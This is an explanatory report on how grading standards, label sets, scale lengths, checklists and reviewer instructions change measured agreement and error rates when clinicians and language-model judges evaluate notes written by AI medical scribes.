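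Chung and colleagues changed the scoring, not the grading guide. The clinicians and the judge still chose among three labels, and the researchers combined two of those labels afterwards. Graders given only two labels might decide some cases differently.

Merging the two negative labels would raise overall agreement between clinicians by less than 14 percentage points, based on the preprint's counts. The preprint doesn't report the actual increase. At most 2,455 of the 13,290 statements split the clinicians between those two labels alone, and agreement on each of these would rise from 33% to 100%. Agreement on each of the 478 statements with three-way splits would rise from 0% to 33%.

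The guide can keep the distinction that doctors need when they correct a note, because evaluators can merge the labels after grading, as Chung and colleagues did.

### Using fewer points on a scale

Some reviewers give scores instead of labels, and a shorter scale raises percent agreement in much the same way. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators rated 55 cases from 1 to 5 on several qualities. On freedom from hallucination, the groups gave the same score 74.5% of the time, and counting scores within one point as agreement raised this to 100%. Yet kappa was 0, which can happen when nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5. The higher percentage is therefore not evidence that the groups noticed the same faults.

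A study from outside note grading suggests that a shorter scale can do more than this. In *Classification of speech nasality of individuals with cleft lip and palate*, students who rated the same speech sample twice gave it the same rating 53.75% of the time on a four-point scale and 72.00% of the time on a three-point scale. If they had used all the points equally often, chance agreement would have risen only from 25% to 33%, so chance would explain only part of the gain. But these figures compare each student's ratings with that student's own earlier ones, so they don't show whether different graders agree more on a shorter scale.

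Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, tried their framework on recordings of 40 real visits. According to Fox and colleagues, agreement between evaluators changed when five-point ratings became three-point ones, but they don't say whether it rose or fell, or by how much. If the three-point scale was made by combining neighbouring scores, exact agreement can only have risen or stayed the same, while a chance-corrected coefficient could have risen or fallen.

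Borisov and colleagues tested scales of 4, 5, 7 and 10 points with six automated judges scoring summaries of patient records, and found no clear overall effect of scale size. All six judges agreed less with the radiologists on the four-point and seven-point scales than on the five-point scale. Going from five points to four lowered agreement, measured by Kendall's W and averaged over five qualities such as relevance and completeness, by 0.01 to 0.07. The radiologists had scored from 1 to 5, so the judges may have done better on the five-point scale simply because it was the same one.

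The judges also had trouble scoring consistently. One of them, a Mistral model, scored the completeness of a single summary as 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10. It listed the same faults each time, but only on the ten-point scale did it score the summary below the midpoint. A label such as "contradicted" avoids this problem because its meaning doesn't depend on how many other labels there are.

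### Describing the scores in more detail

Borisov and colleagues tested whether longer definitions reduce disagreement, using three versions of the judge's instructions. The shortest named the quality and the range of scores, the second also described the lowest and highest scores, and the third described every score. For hallucination, which had only two possible scores, they compared the shortest version with one that described both.

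The table gives Kendall's W with the radiologists (0.5 means unrelated rankings).

| Judge | Five qualities: no description | Ends described | Every score described | Hallucination: no description | Both scores described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
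| Granite 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| T-Pro 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the five qualities, describing only the two ends of the scale was best or joint best for every judge, but it beat the shortest instructions by no more than 0.01. Describing every score was worse than describing the ends by 0.01 to 0.05. These differences are small, and agreement was weak throughout, because even the highest figure, 0.66, corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.32.

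Judges with the longest instructions also tended to give lower scores. Borisov and colleagues suggest that a judge with a long list of requirements marks a summary down for missing one of them, even if the summary is mostly right. Similarly, if a guide for labelling statements listed six conditions for "supported", a judge might reject a sound claim because it couldn't confirm one of them.

For hallucination, the longer instructions helped three judges and hurt three, and the average stayed at 0.44. The three that got worse were all built on Qwen models. That may be a real pattern, but with records from only 30 patients it could also be chance. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a definition that helps one judge will help another.

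People may benefit more from detail. In *Rubric vs. numeric rating scale*, four evaluators scored root canal treatments by dental students, once with a written rubric and once with a plain numeric scale. Agreement on the overall score was substantial with the rubric and moderate with the scale. The rubric improved agreement on the treatment itself, such as preparing and filling the canal, but agreement on the presentation and content of the students' portfolios was slight or fair with either method. A detailed guide for medical notes might similarly help graders agree on concrete questions, such as whether a wrong dose counts as a contradiction, but help less with debatable inferences.

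### Checklists and training

Another approach is to decide what the record contains before anyone grades a note. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) describes a way to do this for notes of recorded consultations. According to Fox and colleagues, its developers proposed the method because expert evaluators of generated notes had disagreed substantially.

Clinicians first make a checklist of the facts in the audio recording. To measure faithfulness, the graders all use this checklist to mark each item in the note correct or incorrect. In the paper's example, the note records the onset of a headache for the past day, and the grader finds support for it in two checklist items, "Headache" and "1 day". The graders also mark each item in the note as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Finally, to measure completeness, they mark which checklist items the note fully reports.

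For the man with stomach pain, the checklist might include burning pain, a duration of three weeks, worsening after meals, and a rash with penicillin. The list would prevent disagreements caused by one grader missing the remark about penicillin. Graders could still disagree about the peptic ulcer, which wouldn't be on the list because nobody mentioned it. And if whoever wrote the list missed the rash, every grader who relied on it would agree that a correct allergy was incorrect.

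Training is the other common remedy. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes the PDSQI-9, a questionnaire for scoring model-written summaries of clinical notes. The researchers trained their raters before the scoring began, and report two measures of how well the raters agreed:

| | Intraclass correlation, average of several raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
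|---|---|---|
| Whole questionnaire | 0.867 | 0.575 |
| "Accurate" item | 0.791 | 0.394 |

The intraclass correlation used here estimates the reliability of several raters' average score and ignores differences in how strict they are. Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely their individual scores match, after correcting for chance, so it falls if one rater always scores a point lower than the others.

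Averaging makes a large difference. If $r_k$ is the reliability of an average over $k$ raters, the reliability of a single rater is

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

For example, a reliability of 0.867 for the average of five raters corresponds to 0.57 for one rater, and 0.791 corresponds to 0.43. A hospital that plans to have one clinician review each summary should therefore expect reliability closer to the figures in the right-hand column. The item on accuracy, which is the closest of the nine to faithfulness, has the lower figures.

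The study had no group that used the same questionnaire without training, so we can't tell how much of this agreement came from training.

### A procedure applied to two statements

Some of the steps below have some evidence behind them, and others follow from the difficulties graders run into. They apply only to what a note says. The guide should state that missing facts don't count, because judges can confuse omissions with unsupported statements. Fox and colleagues mention a trial by the British medicines regulator in which an automated judge did this, while radiologists kept the two separate.

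1. Name the source record, say which parts of it to treat as complete, and split the text into atomic claims.
2. Look for a passage that establishes the whole claim, and check that nobody retracts it later. If there is one, quote it and label the claim supported.
3. If there isn't, look for a passage that cannot be true if the claim is true. If there is one, quote it and label the claim contradicted. Otherwise, label the claim unsupported.
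4. Record separately whether the source establishes part of the claim, and whether a clinician could reasonably infer the claim from it.
5. Grade the severity of any error.

The table applies them to two statements about the man with stomach pain, with the transcript as the only source record. The first statement is invented, and the second is the diagnosis listed in the generated note.

| Step | "He takes 800 mg of ibuprofen nearly every day." | "He has peptic ulcer disease." |
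|---|---|---|
| 2. Does the record establish it? | No. He takes ibuprofen nearly every day, but not at that dose. | No. The doctor never names a diagnosis. |
| 3. Does the record conflict with it? | Yes. He says the dose is 400 mg. | No. |
| Label | Contradicted | Unsupported |
| 4. Partial support or inference? | Partial support, for the drug and the frequency | An ulcer is a reasonable possibility, but the record doesn't justify stating it as fact. |
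| 5. Severity | Probably minor | Probably major |

The inference is recorded separately, so a reader who accepts it could count the ulcer as supported without anyone grading the note again. In the first statement, the conflict over the dose decides the label, but the doctor can see from the remark about partial support that only the number needs correcting.

The severity grades are the two levels that Asgari and colleagues used. The doctor has already stopped the ibuprofen, so the wrong dose is unlikely to change the man's treatment. But a later doctor might take the ulcer as settled and not look for another cause of the pain. The contradicted statement about the dose is therefore less serious than the statement about the ulcer. Grading severity last should stop a grader from passing a false statement because it looks harmless.

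The first step has the most evidence. Clinicians agreed more often on atomic claims than on sentences, and VeriFact's judge agreed with them more often when it had more of the chart. But nobody has measured whether telling graders which lists to treat as complete helps them agree about a patient's chart.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is based on reasoning alone. VeriFact's judge follows a different order, but Chung and colleagues used one fixed set of instructions, so their results can't show which order works better. Requiring the judge to quote a conflicting passage might make it less likely to choose Not Supported where clinicians choose Not Addressed.

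Only part of step 4 has been tried. Graders have separated explicit from implied statements fairly consistently in everyday text, but there is no such result for medical reports. No one has tested recording partial support next to the main label instead of as a separate label.

For step 5, Fox and colleagues had a physician author grade 20 missing facts to check a written three-grade severity rubric. The physician's grade matched the existing one for 14 (70%) and was one grade away for the other six. Two people picking grades at random would be within one grade of each other 78% of the time, so the exact matches are more useful. The physician also regraded 20 confirmed errors, matching the existing grade on 16 and grading the other four higher. These results suggest that graders can apply a short severity scale with moderate consistency, but they don't show whether severity grading should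 come last.

An evaluator could test the whole procedure by randomly assigning clinicians to the old guide or the new one and having both groups label the same statements. The evaluator would then compare the groups' specific agreement on "contradicted" and on "unsupported", because the many supported statements would dominate overall agreement.

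## How much does the grading standard change the reported error rate?

The wording of a review instruction can more than triple the share of notes reported to contain an error. Fox and colleagues had the same language model review the same proposed errors in 115 notes under two instructions. Under the refute-first instruction, which was to reject a proposed error if rejecting it was at all defensible, the model flagged 27.8% of the notes. Under the pre-signature instruction, which was to keep an error if a reviewer would want it corrected before signing, the model flagged 96.5%.

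The 115 notes came from a larger audit, which found errors in about one note in three.

### The audit of three scribes

The audit used 142 consultations in English. In 57, British primary-care clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Three commercial scribes, anonymized as A, B and C, turned the consultations into 565 notes without access to any patient record.

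Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then checked each of these against the full note and transcript under the refute-first instruction. An error counted if both reviewers kept it, or if they disagreed and a third model, GPT-5.4, voted to keep it. This left 618 errors in 177 notes, which is 31.3% of all notes (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

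That figure includes missing facts as well as unfaithful statements. Missing facts made up 143 of the 618 errors in the audit, and 15.4% of notes had at least one. Between 16% and 31% of notes therefore had an error of another kind, usually an invented or incorrect statement.

The 618 also includes repeats, because several searches could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors if they group those that a single correction would fix, and 352 to 529 if they group those with similar descriptions. Repeats don't affect the share of notes with an error.

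The mix of consultations affects the error rate, which was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American visits and lower for the consultations the researchers wrote. Some errors might not occur in a hospital where the scribe can see the patient's record. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

### The same proposed errors under two instructions

Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the 565 notes for the experiment. Those 115 notes had 1,295 proposed errors in total. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these errors again, using the same evidence and settings but the pre-signature instruction, which tells the reviewer to keep even errors that are "minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". Fox and colleagues already had each reviewer's separate verdicts from the audit, so they could compare four reviews of the same material.

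| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors kept | Notes flagged | Errors kept per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute-first | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute-first | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling splits | Refute-first | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Pre-signature | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% | 8.90 |

With the new instruction, Claude changed its verdict on 902 proposed errors, always from reject to keep. The pre-signature review also kept all 134 errors that the full panel had kept. The instruction seems to have lowered the threshold for counting something as an error without changing which errors looked worst.

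The choice of model also affected the reported error rate. Under the same refute-first instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude. Across the whole audit, at least one of the two models kept 1,235 proposed errors, but both kept only about a third of these (423). Using a third model to settle the 812 disagreements gave a total close to Claude's, because the third model agreed with Claude in 531 of them. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5.5 alone, they would have reported errors in most of the notes.

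An earlier panel of three reviewers from one older model family kept 37.3% of the errors proposed in a pilot with 121 notes. The notes and searches also differed, so the models may not explain the whole difference. Still, a supplier that replaces its automated judge could report a lower error rate without improving its scribe.

The 79.0% is the share of proposed errors that the reviewer upheld. It doesn't mean that 79% of the statements in the notes were wrong.

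The 96.5% depends heavily on how thoroughly Claude searched. The searches proposed about eleven errors per note, and only one of the 115 notes had no proposed errors. A reviewer that keeps four out of five proposed errors will flag almost any note with that many. With only one search per note, the pre-signature rate would probably have been much lower.

Some of the increase also comes from omissions and text under the wrong heading, which are not faithfulness errors. They made up 31% of the errors kept by the full panel and 46% of those kept under the pre-signature instruction. The total count rises between sevenfold and eightfold, but without these errors it rises nearly sixfold, from about 93 to about 550.

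The experiment can't show which part of the instruction made the difference, because several parts changed at once. Under the refute-first version, the reviewer must reject an error when uncertain or when the error is clinically immaterial, and must accept synonyms, standard documentation habits and justified clinical inference as defences of the note. The pre-signature version drops all of these rules and includes an explicit instruction to report minor errors.

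Neither rate is the true one, since nobody has a complete, independent list of the errors in these notes. The two clinicians who checked samples for the study saw 13 possible errors that the panel had rejected, and they accepted all 13, which suggests that their standard was closer to the pre-signature one. Those 13 came from 1,697 that the panel had rated highly important but still rejected. If all 1,697 were genuine, the audit would have found about 2,300 errors instead of 618. Thirteen examples are far too few to establish that, and the clinicians may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown.

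The study has other limits. Fox and colleagues ran the panel once, with settings that allow its answers to vary, so they don't know how much a second run would differ. The same model proposed the errors and was one of the two reviewers, although it was the harsher one. It also discarded 7,780 proposed errors before the review, and nobody checked those. Clinicians examined only 33 of the 618 final errors, and Fox was the clinician for 21 of those 33.

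The researchers sell evaluation tools, so they stand to gain if hospitals decide they need to measure error rates more carefully. They used none of their commercial products for these results, and they released the instructions and verdicts. They did not name the scribe products or release the scribes' notes, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check each scribe's error rate.

### Two meanings of "strict"

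The refute-first instruction, which Fox and colleagues call strict, gave the lower error rate. But in the Augnito experiment, the stricter judge gave the higher rate, 35.2% compared with 9.1% for the less strict judge.

Augnito's literal judge required every statement in the note to have a direct basis in the transcript, so more statements failed. The refute-first reviewers were strict about the proposed errors instead. They counted an error only if it survived their objections, so more statements passed.

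In the note about the man with stomach pain, the literal judge rejected the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease because the doctor never named it. A refute-first reviewer would probably accept the diagnosis, because justified clinical inference counts as a defence. On this point, the "strict" instruction in one study resembles the tolerant instruction in the other.

The table compares three cases. The literal judge's answers are results from the Augnito paper, and the other answers are predictions based on the wording of the instructions.

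| What the note contains | Literal judge | Refute-first reviewer | Pre-signature reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emesis", where the speaker described vomiting | Error | No error | Probably no error |
| Peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never named | Error | Probably no error | Probably an error |
| An allergy to sulfonamides, which nobody mentioned | Error | Error | Error |

A supplier that advertises a low error rate "under a strict standard" may have accepted every doubtful statement in its notes. The buyer needs to know whether reviewers had to justify accepting a statement or justify marking it as an error.

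### Which errors survive

The refute-first instruction also changes which kinds of error appear in the results. The table shows how often the full panel kept each kind during the audit. It leaves out omissions, mix-ups of left and right, and errors from the open-ended search.

| Proposed error | Number reviewed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
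| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Denial recorded as a report, or the reverse | 167 | 14.4% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| History recorded as an examination finding | 225 | 8.0% |
| Note contradicts itself | 341 | 7.6% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A wrong dose is hard to defend when the transcript gives the correct one. A statement that a plan was carried out could still be true even if the transcript doesn't confirm it, because staff may have acted after the recording ended.

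A low count of plans recorded as done is therefore weak evidence that scribes rarely make this mistake. The dedicated search proposed 552 such errors, and the panel kept 25. It would have kept about 136 if it had accepted them at the same rate as fabrications. The errors it kept were usually serious. In the final set of 618 errors, which includes some that other searches found, two groups consist of tests, prescriptions or orders that the note wrongly recorded as done or issued. The AI severity grader rated 44 of the 46 errors in these groups critical, meaning that they could plausibly affect treatment or safety.

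Kinds of error differ less under the pre-signature instruction. In the sample of 115 notes, the full panel kept between 2.8% and 30.8% of each kind, while the pre-signature reviewer kept between 63.0% and 94.3%. The share kept rose most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% to 88.5%. Such text is easy to defend as accurate, but a clinician would still want to move it.

The gap between the scribes also shrank. The share of proposed errors that the panel upheld was about 4.5 times as high for Scribe C as for Scribe A. Under the pre-signature instruction, Scribe B had the highest share, only about 1.2 times the lowest. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A received a transcript while two others received audio.

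### When clinicians search for errors themselves

In the experiment on instructions, every reviewer judged errors that a model had already proposed. A second preprint by Bergman and colleagues, posted on 21 August 2026, gives some indication of what clinicians find when they review notes unaided. All its authors are affiliated with the company whose scribe they tested. They compared the scribe's notes with clinicians' notes for 385 simulated consultations across five countries. According to Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the scribe's notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%.

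If the automated reviewer was right about every note, the clinicians missed at least three-quarters of the faulty ones. If the clinicians were right, at least three-quarters of the reviewer's flags were false alarms. Both could easily have misjudged some notes, and we can't tell from the rates alone how many errors each made.

The clinicians who checked samples for the audit accepted almost every error they were shown. This is consistent with the low rate for unaided clinicians, because it is easier to recognise an error that someone points out than to find it in a long note. But the AC1 of 0.24 in Bergman and colleagues' earlier preprint suggests that clinicians don't always agree about flagged errors. If a company describes its error rate as "verified by clinicians", a buyer should ask whether the clinicians searched the notes or only judged a list of suspected errors.

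### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues found no evidence in the transcript for 1.47% of sentences. This looks tiny beside an audit that found errors in 31.3% of notes, but a note contains many sentences. If every sentence had a 1.47% chance of being wrong, and errors were independent of one another, the chance that a 30-sentence note contained at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

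or about 36%. For a 10-sentence note it would be 14%, and for a 60-sentence note 59%. A scribe that writes longer notes can therefore have more notes with errors even if its sentences are just as reliable.

Errors usually aren't independent, however. A scribe that mishears a name or assumes the wrong sex may repeat the mistake throughout the note, and a poor recording can cause errors in several statements. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, all 18 errors that assigned a family illness to the wrong relative came from a single consultation. When errors cluster like this, the same number of wrong sentences affects fewer notes.

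Asgari and colleagues found the 191 sentences in 450 notes, which averaged about 29 sentences each. The table shows how many notes would be affected, depending on how the 191 sentences were distributed among them.

| How the 191 sentences are distributed | Notes affected | Share of 450 notes |
|---|---|---|
| One per affected note | 191 | 42% |
| At random | About 156 | 35% |
| Three per affected note | 64 | 14% |
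| Ten per affected note | 20 | 4% |

The sentence-level rate is 1.47% in every row. A reader who knows only that rate can't work out how many patients have a faulty note.

The audit gives some evidence that errors in commercial scribes' notes cluster somewhat. It counted 618 errors, an average of 1.09 per note. If they had been scattered at random, about two-thirds of the notes would have contained at least one, but only 31.3% did. Much of this gap comes from counting the same mistake more than once. Even so, the lowest estimate of 265 distinct errors would affect about 37% of notes if scattered at random, which is still above the actual share.

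### What NHS England asks for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests safety checks for hospitals in England. These include clarifying the supplier's evidence of accuracy, with users such as clinicians validating the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions". NHS England published the current version on 29 July 2026.

NHS England says that safety considerations "can include" asking for this evidence, though Fox and colleagues describe it as a requirement. NHS England is firmer about scribes already in use, telling hospitals to audit clinical documentation and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

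The guidance has no standard method for calculating an error rate. It doesn't specify whether to count sentences or notes, whether to accept clinical inferences, or how certain a reviewer must be before calling something an error. NHS England expected to publish an approach for consistent evaluation in early 2026, but the July version of the guidance still describes it as forthcoming.

NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England only does preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, and it does not endorse the products. In its notice inviting applications, it asked for evidence of benefit and accepted case studies or reports.

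The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, explains in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a scribe intended only to summarise a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The guidance does not cover the safe use of such products and refers English hospitals back to NHS England.

Researchers haven't settled on a method either. According to Fox and colleagues, the 2026 scoping review *Validating Digital Scribes* found that studies test scribes in very different ways, which makes products hard to compare.

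Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use across the health service in England. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, has collected examples of their mistakes. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the covering of the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told there was damage. Cases like this show that serious contradictions reach patients, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody knows how many other notes were checked.

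The error rate in the experiment's 115 notes was 28%, 55% or 97%, depending on the model and the instruction, and a supplier could truthfully report any of these figures. To compare two suppliers, a hospital would need to apply the same searches and the same review to both, preferably on the same consultations. Fox and colleagues have released their method, which cost about $530 in model fees for 565 notes. The hospital would also need a large enough sample, because with 115 notes the 95% interval around the 27.8% rate ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two scribes whose true rates were ten points apart.
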